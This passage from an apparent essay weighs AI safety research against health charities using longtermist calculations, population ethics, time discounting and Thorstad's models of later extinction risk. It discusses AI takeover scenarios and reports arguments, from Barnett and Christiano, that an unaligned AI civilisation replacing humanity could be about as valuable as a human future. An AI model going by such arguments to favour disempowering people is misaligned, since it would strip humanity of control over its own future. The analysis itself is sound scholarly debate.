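| Low | 10¹⁸ | A one-in-a-billion chance that they do, and no chance of anything larger |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | Humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, with no chance of digital minds or space settlement |

The claim that no reasonable estimate falls below 10²⁴ is too strong. Newberry describes an extremely sceptical reader who thinks humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going beyond it, and who expects a trillionth of future resources to go to digital minds. He reports that this reader should still expect 10²⁸ lives, but the inputs he lists multiply to only about 10²³, a tenth of the supposed minimum. Someone slightly more sceptical could still be reasonable. The restricted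 estimate is therefore the best test of whether the argument works.

The Doomsday Argument is an objection to all of these numbers. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, everyone born so far belongs to the first 0.1% of humanity. We would be unlikely to find ourselves so early, so a vast future is correspondingly improbable. Newberry replies that philosophers have not agreed that this reasoning is sound. If we also assume that we were more likely to exist at all in a world with many people, the two effects cancel out exactly. Even if we accept the argument, the charities do not become the better choice. In its simple form, it leaves about a 1 in 1,000 chance that at least a thousand times as many people will live as have lived so far. That chance alone is worth 10¹¹ expected lives, enough for the research to save a million.

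### From the cost of delay to the priority of safety

The modern argument from the size of the future began with Bostrom (2003), who considered in *Astronomical Waste* what is lost when humanity delays settling space. He observed that stars are already burning unused, so each year of delay wastes energy that could have supported people. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological people, the supercluster could support 10²³ at a time, and that many potential lives would be lost with each century of delay, or more than ten trillion per second.

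For digital minds, Bostrom used a published estimate that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second. A human brain needs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so one star could run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. Each second of delay then prevents about 10²⁹ lives, by his rounding.

These figures seem to show that nothing matters as much as faster technology. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay and a catastrophe take away very different shares of the same future. Suppose that the resources last for a billion years and that humanity would use them at a steady rate. A delay of *D* years then loses a fraction *D* ÷ 1 billion of the total, while lowering the probability of catastrophe by *d* gains a fraction *d*. The two are equal when

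**D = d × 1 billion years**

Reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million because galaxies last for several billion years. For the running example's reduction of 1 in 100,000, the equivalent delay is 10,000 years. Applying this ratio to the pace of AI also requires knowing whether a delay would lower the risk at all.

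The number of stars does not appear in this formula because doubling the size of the future doubles both the loss from delay and the value of safety. The priority of safety therefore depends only on how long the future is compared with any delay that people could cause. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk. He adds that the argument works for people who value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness, provided these goods add up across people and don't count for much less when they come later.

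Bostrom also asked what follows for someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist in any case. If nobody then alive would live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, extinction would mean that each of the world's six billion people lost an average of about 40 years of life. Bostrom judged this loss comparable in scale to those from poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that such a person should treat extinction as a very important concern, but not one that overrides all others. The present-lives calculation supports a similar conclusion.

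### One millionth of one percentage point

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) to show that the conclusion doesn't depend on space settlement or digital minds. His calculation, as set out in Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), assumes that one billion people, an eighth of the present population, live on Earth at any time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point lowers its probability by 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million. The expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

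The multiplication is correct, but Thorstad objects that the reduction in risk is larger than it looks, because it applies to the risk over the whole billion years, not just this century. If later catastrophes are likely, we should expect far fewer than 10¹⁶ future lives even if we survive the present one.

Later estimates were higher. In *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom supposes that one star in ten has a planet that people could make habitable, with a billion inhabitants for a billion years. Newberry gives the result as 10³⁵ lives. Bostrom's estimate with digital minds is at least 10⁵⁸, assuming that no alien civilisation has claimed part of the universe first. These figures count the lives that could exist if all went well, without accounting for how likely that is, so they can't be compared directly with the expected numbers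 above.

### The running example with future lives

The table below multiplies each estimate by the running example's risk reduction of 1 in 100,000.

| Lives lost in a catastrophe | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life | Compared with the charities' 286,000 | Risk reduction that would match the charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (present people only) | 82,000 | $12,200 | 0.29 times | 1 in 29,000 |
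| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 1 billion | $1 | 3,500 times | 1 in 350 million |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 10 trillion | $0.0001 | 35 million times | 1 in 3.5 trillion |
| 10²⁴ (main) | 10¹⁹ | $0.0000000001 | 35 trillion times | 1 in 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Even the restricted estimate reverses the earlier ranking by a wide margin. The 82,000 present lives are now less than a hundredth of 1% of the total, so the total would be almost the same if the catastrophe killed no one alive today. Greaves and colleagues do the same calculation for a donation of £10,000 and find that giving it to AI safety does as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while giving it to the best health programmes saves about four.

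The figure of $1 per life is an average that depends entirely on the 1 case in 100,000 where the money prevents a catastrophe and preserves a future of 100 trillion people. A health charity that offered to save lives for $1 each would be promising to save people reliably, whereas this money would save no one in the other 99,999 cases.

Greaves and MacAskill present their results as lives saved per $100, and compare AI with pandemics and asteroids. Their health benchmark is bednets, which cost $4,000 per life saved, or 0.025 lives per $100. Using vitamin A instead, at $3,500 per life, would raise the benchmark only to 0.029.

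| Project | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy ($1 billion) | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| NASA's past search for large asteroids ($71 million) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics ($250 billion) | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids ($1.2 billion) | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
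| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Of these risks, asteroids have the best evidence, because astronomers can count them. The chance that one more than 10 km across will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids therefore lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion. This is still far better value than bednets on the main estimate of the future, but far worse on the restricted estimate.

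Of the projects still open to funders, only AI safety beats bednets on the restricted estimate, by a factor of 4,000. The claim that strong longtermism holds even if humanity never leaves the Earth therefore depends on the AI figure, for which the authors have no hard evidence. The asteroid figures have good evidence behind them but still vary widely. Greaves and colleagues, using an older study, assume that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a 1 in a million risk of extinction, at a cost of $400 per life. Searching for the remaining asteroids costs over $3 million per life on the same estimate of the future. Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about the chance of extinction, though the projects also differ.

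### How small the reduction can become

With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the research matches the charities if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 350 million. In the running example, that is 1/350,000 of the baseline risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume a reduction of 1/100, so the research would still do better than the charities if their figure were 3,000 times too high.

Jones's baseline implies a reduction of about 1 in 8 million, which also passes this test easily. Multiplying that by 10¹⁴ lives gives an expected 12.5 million lives saved at $80 each, about 44 times as many as the charities would save.

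The cost of the research has similarly little influence. Counting what the charities would have done with the money as a loss, the net gain from choosing the research is

**net gain in lives = d × L − cost ÷ $3,500**

In the running example, the net gain is 1 billion minus 286,000 lives. If the same risk reduction cost $10 billion, the second term would grow to 2.9 million lives, and the net gain would fall by only about 0.3%. The cost would have to reach $3.5 trillion, around an eighth of one year's US GDP, before the charities could save as many lives with the same money. Even that assumes they could keep saving lives at $3,500 each, which they could not do at anything near that scale. On the main estimate, the break-even cost is more than a billion times US GDP.

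Lowering the charities' cost per life saved does not change which option comes out ahead either. *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* quotes an interview in which Bill Gates put the usual cost of saving a life at $2,000 or $3,000. At $2,000, $1 billion would save 500,000 people. If only present lives count, this raises the charities' lead from 3.5 times to about 6. Against a billion expected lives, it reduces the research's lead from 3,500 times to 2,000. Cost still matters to a funder choosing among ways of reducing the risk, because money wasted on one project is not available for the others.

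With a threshold this low, unmeasured side effects could also change the result. If $1 billion of vitamin A lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 350 million, perhaps because healthier societies are more stable, that reduction would be worth as much as all the lives the vitamin A saved directly. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to help people now were also the best way to help the far future. That is a fair reason to doubt that the charities' side effects match the benefits of work aimed at preventing catastrophe, but it doesn't show that such work succeeds. If safety research on balance raised the risk by 1 in 350 million, for instance by helping companies build powerful AI sooner, the expected harm would be as large as all the good the charities could have done.

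## Deciding whose welfare counts and what an AI takeover would destroy

On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the running example's $1 billion of safety research saves a billion lives in expectation, compared with 286,000 for the health charities. That estimate depends on the assumptions that a person who might be born in ten thousand years counts as much as a child who needs vitamin A now, and that an AI takeover would leave nothing of value behind. People dispute both, and some alternative assumptions reduce the billion to 82,000 or turn it into an expected loss.

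### People who might never exist

The long-run calculation follows the total view, which ranks outcomes by how much welfare they contain, regardless of whose it is. On this view, a good life that never begins is a loss in the same way as a life cut short.

One argument for the total view starts with a couple who could have no child, a child with a decent life, or the same child with an excellent life. Many people feel that having a child makes the world neither better nor worse. But if the decent life and the excellent life are each exactly as good as no child, they must be equally good, and the excellent life is plainly better. The total view avoids this contradiction by counting both lives as improvements. Someone who wants to keep the intuition can instead say that having no child is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to having one, but they then have trouble comparing any two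 futures with different numbers of people.

The best-known difficulty for the total view is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of excellent lives, there is a larger population of lives barely worth living that contains more welfare, so the total view ranks it higher. Suppose that a life barely worth living has a thousandth of the welfare of an excellent one. A future with 10¹⁸ such lives then contains ten times as much welfare as a future with 10¹⁴ excellent lives. Some philosophers accept the conclusion and think it seems repugnant because we grasp large numbers poorly. Others hold that each extra life adds less value as the population grows. That doesn't necessarily favour the charities over the research. If the value of the future levelled off at the equivalent of a trillion good lives, the research would still save the equivalent of 10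 million in expectation.

Person-affecting views deny that it is a loss when possible future people never exist. Greaves and colleagues, adapting a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson, summarize the position as caring "about making lives good but not about making good lives". The main argument is that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the people who would have come later never exist, so they are deprived of nothing. On this view, the present-lives calculation is roughly right, and the charities are the better choice.

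The non-identity problem is the standard objection to a strict person-affecting view. Suppose a government chooses between conserving a country's soil and exhausting it. The choice affects where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries the people alive under one policy would be entirely different from those alive under the other. If the government exhausts the soil, these later people live poor lives that are still worth living, and none of them can complain, because they would not have existed under the other policy. On a strict person-affecting view, there is therefore nothing wrong with the policy's effect on them, which most people find hard to believe.

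Defenders have tried to repair the view. A "wide" version matches each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compares how well the matched people fare, even if they are different individuals. On this version, exhausting the soil is wrong. A "narrow" version compares only the same individuals and treats futures with different people as incomparable, which is why Greaves and MacAskill dismiss it as implausible.

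A funder's choice between these views can also change which AI policies they favour. In earlier work, Bostrom counted future people in full and put safety far ahead of speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting stance and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, points out that some of Bostrom's cases favour an immediate launch at a 95% risk of doom, and that focusing only on people alive today is out of character for Bostrom.

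### Discounting lives for their date

A pure time discount of 1% a year divides the value of a life by 1.01 for every year before it begins. A life that begins in 1,000 years therefore counts about 1/21,000 as much as one that begins today, since 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 21,000.

| Years from now | Lives that count as much as one life today, at 1% | The same, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 2.7 |
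| 10,000 | 10⁴³ | 22,000 |

The case for a zero rate is that these exchange rates look absurd as moral judgments. By the same rule, someone in 1026 could have judged one life in their own time to be worth 21,000 lives today. Greaves and MacAskill describe the zero rate as almost universally accepted among moral philosophers and reasonably widespread among economists. The claim about economists is somewhat overstated, since only 38% of those with expertise in discounting agreed with a zero rate in the survey Greaves and MacAskill cite.

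Economists who favour discounting future welfare often argue that people are impatient and that a democratic government should act on its citizens' preferences. This justifies discounting later years of one's own life better than it justifies discounting other people's lives. Another argument is that a zero discount rate demands too much. If an investment benefits every later generation and they all count equally, people today may have to give up most of what they consume. This may show that our obligations to the future are limited, but it doesn't show that later lives matter less.

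Partiality is a better reason for giving the future less weight. Parents may favour their own children, and perhaps a generation may favour its contemporaries. But partiality doesn't justify a discount that compounds every year. If a funder gives every future person the same reduced weight, the charities score higher on the restricted estimate only when one present person counts for more than about 4,900 future ones. With a 1% annual discount, the ratio passes 4,900 after about 850 years and keeps growing. Greaves and MacAskill cite work by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen for the view that plausible kinds of partiality would not reduce the future's weight enough to defeat longtermism.

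With a 1% discount, the research no longer beats the charities on the restricted estimate, but on the main estimate the result depends on when people settle space. One way to reach the main estimate is to assume a 0.1% chance that biological people fill the Solar System, with 10¹⁹ lives in each century. If they filled it 1,000 years from now, the discounted value of that chance would be about 480 billion lives, and the research would save nearly 5 million. If they filled it 2,000 years from now, the same chance would add only about 230 to the number of lives saved. The research beats the charities only if settlement comes within about 1,400 years.

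Uncertainty is a separate reason to discount future welfare. If humanity may die out before the year 3000, people in that year count for less in the expected-value sum because they may not exist, even if the rate of pure time preference is zero.

### What an AI takeover would destroy

An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would leave an empty planet, but a misaligned AI might go on to settle the stars for their resources. Greaves and MacAskill observe that an AI trying to build the grandest possible temples, or as many paperclips as it could, would have a use for an enormous workforce. Nearly all of the workers might be AIs, and if they can be happy or miserable, an impartial observer has to count their welfare.

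Write *r* for the value of the AI's civilisation as a share of the value of the human future it replaces. The long-run loss from a takeover is then

**(1 − r) × value of the human future**

The calculations so far used *r* = 0. At *r* = 0.5, the research saves 500 million lives on the restricted estimate instead of a billion. The charities do more good only when *r* exceeds 0.9998, because the human future is so large that losing a five-thousandth of it is worse than all the deaths the charities could prevent. If *r* is well above 1, preventing the takeover makes the long-run future worse.

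An *r* of zero would mean a civilisation with no conscious experience. That is possible even if the AI is extremely capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that an AI must be conscious to be a threat. An AI that plans well can outmanoeuvre people whether or not it feels anything.

Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI, has made the fullest case for an *r* close to 1. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that, on the total view, the value of alignment work is very uncertain and plausibly about neutral. Total utilitarians want satisfied or happy minds, and an AI's preferences can be satisfied as well as a human's. He thinks sophisticated AIs would probably be conscious even if they didn't share human goals. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive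 flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness arises easily. Most theories also explain consciousness in terms of kinds of information processing that machines could share. An AI that makes paperclips might enjoy it, much as some people enjoy owning expensive watches.

Barnett also doubts that humans would fill the universe with happy beings if they stayed in charge. Few people are total utilitarians, and he notes that when humans create other conscious creatures in large numbers, it is mostly for food. AIs trained on human writing might pick up human moral concepts and act on them at least as often as people do. *The standard case for delaying AI* tells longtermists that the argument from an empty future no longer applies directly if an AI civilisation replaces ours. Barnett suspects that many who still use that argument are relying on a preference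 for the human species. He agrees that the deaths of everyone alive would be a disaster, so he supports alignment work, but he opposes long delays to AI.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the question earlier, in a 2018 post that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* discusses. Christiano thinks an unaligned AI could be worth having as a successor, but he warns against comparing AIs to our children. He finds it equally realistic to compare them to companies, in which case an automated PepsiCo might control the universe, doing its own strange version of maximising profit.

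Barnett's critics reasonably reply that someone who sets out to create wonderful lives can probably get far more of them from the same computing power than an economy produces as a by-product. Even if only a small share of people in a human future had that aim, their efforts could create more value than everyone else's consumption. To match that value, an AI civilisation would need members with a similar aim, and nobody currently knows how to give an AI that aim reliably. Barnett answers that nobody has shown that humans are more likely than AIs to pursue it. A commenter on his essay adds that keeping humans in control preserves the choice to hand over to AIs later if they turn out to be good successors. Barnett objects that this choice is only valuable if future humans would make it well.

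Complete ignorance about an AI's values would not by itself make alignment neutral. If *r* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its expected value is 1, as Barnett's position requires, but if it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected loss is half the value of the human future. *r* could also be negative. Pain helps to control animal behaviour, so an AI indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel it. If its civilisation were as bad as the human one would have been good, the loss would be twice the value of the human future. So little is known that a number as precise as 0.9998 is hard to defend, which seems to strengthen the case for treating takeover as a large loss, though we can be more confident that the difference in value would be large than that it would be a loss.

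Other people think that a takeover would be terrible however happy the machines were. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) reports that researchers tend to regard it as an ethical catastrophe, citing Joseph Carlsmith and Leonard Dung, two philosophers who write on AI risk. The reasons it gives include humanity's loss of control over its own future and the disenfranchisement of every human being. These losses don't depend on *r*, but they are hard to express as a number of lives. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds it reasonable to have some confidence that certain present-day AI systems already have wellbeing. If they do, how humans treat AIs is also a moral problem, and a very large one if there are soon millions of them.

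The value of AI successors also affects the dispute about future people. Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI safety matters for the far future even on person-affecting views, because a large population will exist whether or not an AI takes over, and safety research would improve their lives. On a wide person-affecting view, this argument holds if the AI civilisation is populous and its members have bad lives. If the machines feel nothing, there is no large population to be worse off, and the loss is limited to people alive today. A future without sentient beings is therefore among the worst outcomes on the total view but involves no long-run loss on a person-affecting view.

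The restricted estimate makes this harder for them, because it assumes digital minds are impossible. A funder who accepts that assumption and a person-affecting view can expect a large population after a takeover only if the AI, or a dictator who used it, kept many humans alive.

### Whether survival would secure a good future

The formula for the loss assumes that the human future is worth having. The strongest longtermist challenge to the focus on survival comes from one of the people who set out the argument for it. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of a series from the research organisation Forethought, separates surviving from flourishing. Surviving is the probability *S* of avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future with almost no value. Flourishing, *F*, is the value we should expect if we do avoid it, as a share of the best future that is feasible.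 MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as the product

**S × F**

MacAskill puts survival this century (*S*) at over 80% and flourishing (*F*) at under 10%, and uses 80% and 10% to illustrate the argument. Removing every risk to survival would then raise *S* by 20 percentage points and gain 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the value of the best future. Perfecting the future without reducing the risk would gain 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to just 12.5% would gain as much as removing all the risk. In the running example, the baseline risk is 0.1%, so *S* is 99.9% and the ratio rises from 36 to about 9,000.

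These ratios compare the sizes of two problems, not what a funder could achieve on either with $1 billion. On MacAskill's figures, the running example's 1-in-100,000 cut in risk is worth as much as raising *F* from 10% to 10.000125%. Both changes sound easy, but there is even less evidence on how to change *F* than on how to lower the risk. MacAskill calls the difficulty of making progress the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of broadly similar priority. His candidates for raising *F* include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values as well as a willingness to accept correction, and settling early who may claim resources in space and what rights digital beings have.

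The running example counts 10¹⁴ ordinary good lives, while the flourishing score *F* measures the future against the best one possible, which might be vastly better than anything we would now call utopia. A future that scores 10% could easily be worth more than 10¹⁴ ordinary lives, so that score does not divide the example's stakes by ten. MacAskill does give a reason to lower them. A world that only just avoids catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, and so likely to do worse afterwards than the average surviving world. The research changes the outcome in only 1 case in 100,000, and because the world only just avoids catastrophe in that case, the future it saves may be a poor one.

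Alignment alone may do little for flourishing. *Misalignment or misuse?* describes a dilemma in which an AI that pursues its own goals may disempower everyone, while one that reliably obeys its operators gives them more power than any group has ever had. Research that removes the danger of misalignment can increase the danger of misuse.

Some philosophers expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness. Greaves and Tarsney list David Benatar, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, and David Althaus and Lukas Gloor among those who question whether extinction would be bad. Factory farming shows that a richer civilisation can cause more suffering, and a civilisation that settled space could repeat the practice with animals or digital minds on a much larger scale. Asymmetric views raise similar doubts because they give more weight to bad lives than to good ones. Even if the average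 future life were bad by only a hundredth of the amount by which a good life is good, preventing extinction would do as much harm as ten million deaths in the running example.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that a long-lasting civilisation would remain after an AI takeover, so safety research can make the future less bad even if it is bad overall. This is right about research that prevents cruel or indifferent successors, but not if the takeover would have left the universe without any beings that can feel, because pessimists, who expect the future to be bad overall, should welcome that outcome. Pessimists do have reason to fund work against s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and MacAskill accepts that reducing these risks might be the top priority on some values.

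### Comparing the stakes across moral views

The table shows the restricted estimate under each assumption separately. In every row, the risk reduction remains 1 in 100,000 and the catastrophe would kill everyone alive. The charities save 286,000 lives.

| Assumption | Factor applied to the stakes | Expected lives saved by $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, no discount, nothing of value survives a takeover | 1 | 1 billion |
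| Person-affecting view, no populous successor | 1/12,000 | 82,000 |
| Pure time discount of 1% a year | 1/5,500 | 182,000 |
| Pure time discount of 0.1% a year | 1/920 | 1.1 million |
| Each future person counts a hundredth as much as a present one | 1/100 | 10 million |
| AI civilisation half as valuable as the human future | 1/2 | 500 million |
| AI civilisation exactly as valuable | 1/12,000 | 82,000 |
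| AI civilisation twice as valuable | −1 | −1 billion |
| AI civilisation as bad as the human future would be good | 2 | 2 billion |
| 60% chance that future lives are good, 40% that they are equally bad | 1/5 | 200 million |
| Average future life slightly bad, nothing survives a takeover | −1/100 | −10 million |

Few people are certain that the view in any one row is correct. A natural response is to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind and multiply the stakes on each view by one's credence in it, meaning the probability one gives to its being true. A funder might be 99% confident in the person-affecting view and give the total view 1%. The research would then score 0.99 × 82,000 + 0.01 × 1 billion, or about 10 million lives, which is 35 times the charities' score. More than 99% of that score comes from a view the funder thinks is almost certainly false. The research scores higher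 than the charities at any credence in the total view above about 1 in 4,900, and on the main estimate of the future a credence of 1 in 50 trillion would be enough.

Many people refuse to base decisions on a view they think is almost certainly false. Their refusal is easier to defend here than in a case of ordinary risk, because the calculation needs an exchange rate between the two moral theories, and neither theory determines what that rate should be. The calculation above uses one present life saved as the common unit because both views value it. A different method scales each theory so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same size. The person-affecting view then favours the charities by one unit and the total view favours the research by one unit, so a funder who is 99% confident in the person-affecting view gives to the charities.

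The sum is also unstable when high-stakes views point in opposite directions. Suppose the same funder gives 1% to the total view with a good future and 0.9% to a view on which extinction would prevent an equal amount of suffering. The research still wins, with a score of about 1.1 million lives. If the two credences are swapped, it does nearly a million lives' worth of expected harm. The decision then depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between two views the funder hardly believes. Someone who finds that unacceptable might follow the view they think most likely, or give each view influence in proportion to its credence, as in a parliament. Both methods prevent a view from gaining influence just because its stakes are higher, but they can also ignore a real difference in stakes, such as a modest chance that an action is gravely wrong.

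## Allowing for later risks and for how many people would live

On the restricted estimate, the running example's safety research saves a billion lives in expectation, because the estimate assumes that humanity survives for a million years whenever the research prevents an AI catastrophe. But people could still destroy themselves in a later century with engineered viruses, nuclear weapons or something nobody has invented yet. The more likely that is, the fewer lives the research saves in expectation.

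### A future that can end in any century

The philosopher David Thorstad works out the size of this effect in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model by Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing of value comes afterwards. The chance of getting through *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

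**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r**

This sum still includes the risk of extinction this century. If humanity were certain to survive this century, the expected value would be this century's value, *v*, plus that of the same uncertain future starting a hundred years later. That comes to *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. Since extinction leaves nothing, surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, or an average of 1/*r* centuries. That is five centuries if the risk is 20% and a hundred if it is 1%.

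Research that lowers this century's risk by *d* therefore gains *d* × *v*/*r*. If it removes a fraction *f* of the risk, then *d* = *f* × *r*, and *r* cancels:

**value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk = f × v**

Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, because people in the next century will face the same danger. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%.

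Safety work that reduces risk by a fixed absolute amount is less valuable when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times less when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%, because the future it protects is a hundred times shorter. Thorstad points out that people who argue for safety work by insisting that extinction is likely may be strengthening their opponents' case.

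In the running example, let *v* be 10 billion lives, as in the restricted estimate, and keep the absolute risk reduction at 1 in 100,000.

| Total extinction risk per century | Expected centuries, if humanity survives this one | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.9 | 286,000 | $3,500 |
| 20% | 5 | 500,000 | $2,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 million | $100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 million | $10 |
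| None for a million years (restricted estimate) | 10,000 | 1 billion | $1 |

The research still saves more lives than the charities at any risk below 35%. But at 20%, it saves less than twice as many, down from 3,500 times as many, so the charities would save more if the research were half as effective as the example assumes. Estimates near 20% are not unusual among people who work on the subject. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction.

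The 20% covers every source of extinction, whereas the example's baseline of 0.1% covers only AI. Someone who believes the total is 20% probably attributes much of it to AI. If AI accounts for half, and $1 billion still removes 1% of the AI risk, the absolute reduction is 1 in 1,000 and the research saves 50 million lives at $20 each. So, for a given relative reduction in AI risk, a higher estimate of that risk makes AI safety research more valuable, while a higher estimate of other risks makes it less valuable. In this model, the value can never exceed 1% of the lives in a century, or 100 million lives.

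Safety work might also have lasting effects, for instance by founding institutions that protect later generations. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century as *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century. A permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries, but nobody has proposed a project that could achieve it.

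### Three mistakes in published calculations

In his paper on the "moral mathematics" of existential risk, Thorstad applies this reasoning to longtermists' published figures. He thinks these longtermists confuse risk over the whole future with risk in one period, ignore background risk, and neglect how populations change.

Thorstad illustrates the confusion about periods with Bostrom's claim that reducing risk by 1 in 100 million is worth 100 million lives. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting the billion years that Bostrom assumes, the risk in each century must be no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad prints 1.6). That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% risk that many longtermists estimate for this century. People today may be able to influence the next few centuries, but they have little control over the risk half a million years from now. A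 single careless generation can also raise the average greatly. If the aim is an average of one in a million per century, one century at one in ten adds as much risk as 100,000 centuries at the target rate. Bostrom's figure is right only if later centuries will be almost free of risk, in which case a tiny cut in this century's risk would be enough.

Thorstad uses a well-known biosecurity study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to show the effect of background risk. They suppose that $250 billion would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. On their highest estimates of that risk, between 0.5% and 2% per century, the absolute reduction is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000. They multiply this by 10¹⁶ years of life, equivalent to a population of 10 billion lasting a million years.

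The cost is then between $0.125 and $0.50 per year of life. (Thorstad gives the upper figure as $5, apparently by mistake, since the inputs give $0.50.) But if total extinction risk is 20% per century, surviving this century brings an expected five centuries instead of 10,000. That is 2,000 times fewer years, so the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life. Health charities can save a year of life for about $100, so a project that seemed at least 200 times as cost-effective as the charities is now at least 2.5 times less cost-effective.

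The case for the AI research in the running example still holds after the same correction because the research is assumed to be so cheap. On these figures, each unit of risk reduction costs between 1/50 and 1/12 as much through AI research as through biosecurity.

Most long-run estimates also assume that the Earth or the Solar System will hold as many people as it can support. But people have fewer children as they become richer, and demographers think the world's population will probably peak this century and then decline. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, whose projections Thorstad reports, find that if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe happens. At the most optimistic rate they consider, 1.8, the number is about 30 billion.

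Adding the 8.2 billion people alive today brings the number of lives at stake in the running example to between 28 and 38 billion. The research then saves between 282,000 and 382,000 people in expectation, and the lower figure is slightly fewer than the charities save. Any risk of later extinction would reduce these figures further.

A projection that runs for centuries can easily be wrong. Groups that have many children could come to make up most of the population, or technology could make raising children much easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly in the high-fertility groups too, and that children often don't share their parents' enthusiasm for large families. Washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours made parenthood easier, and birth rates fell anyway. These are good reasons to doubt a reversal soon, but weaker evidence about the next thousand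 years, and they don't apply to digital minds. Thorstad notes that a digital population designed to value expansion could be far more likely than people to fill the space available.

### The time of perils

The simple model assumes that the danger never passes. Many people who worry about extinction think instead that we are living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself but humanity has not yet learned to control it. On this hypothesis, the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

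Suppose that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and *q* in every century after that. Surviving this century is then worth

**v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] ÷ r + (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q) ÷ q**

The first term is the value humanity can expect while the danger lasts, and it is never more than *v*/*r*. The second term is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, multiplied by the value of the safe future that follows. Only the second term can be astronomically large, and only if *q* is very small. It shrinks exponentially as *N* grows.

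The table applies Thorstad's formula to the running example, with a risk of 20% per century during the time of perils. The figures are expected lives saved by $1 billion.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1 million | 4.4 million | 1.8 million | 640,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 80 million | 41 million | 14 million | 1.9 million | 500,000 |
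| 0.01% | 800 million | 410 million | 135 million | 15 million | 520,000 |

If the danger ends within two centuries and the risk then falls by a factor of 2,000, to 0.01%, the research saves almost as many lives as on the restricted estimate. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the chance of surviving the other 49 is only about 1 in 56,000, and the result is nearly the same as if the danger never ended. Thorstad compares the shorter danger to a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and the longer one to the same chance on each day of a year. Someone facing the weekend should do almost anything to survive it, because a long life may follow, while someone facing the year will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

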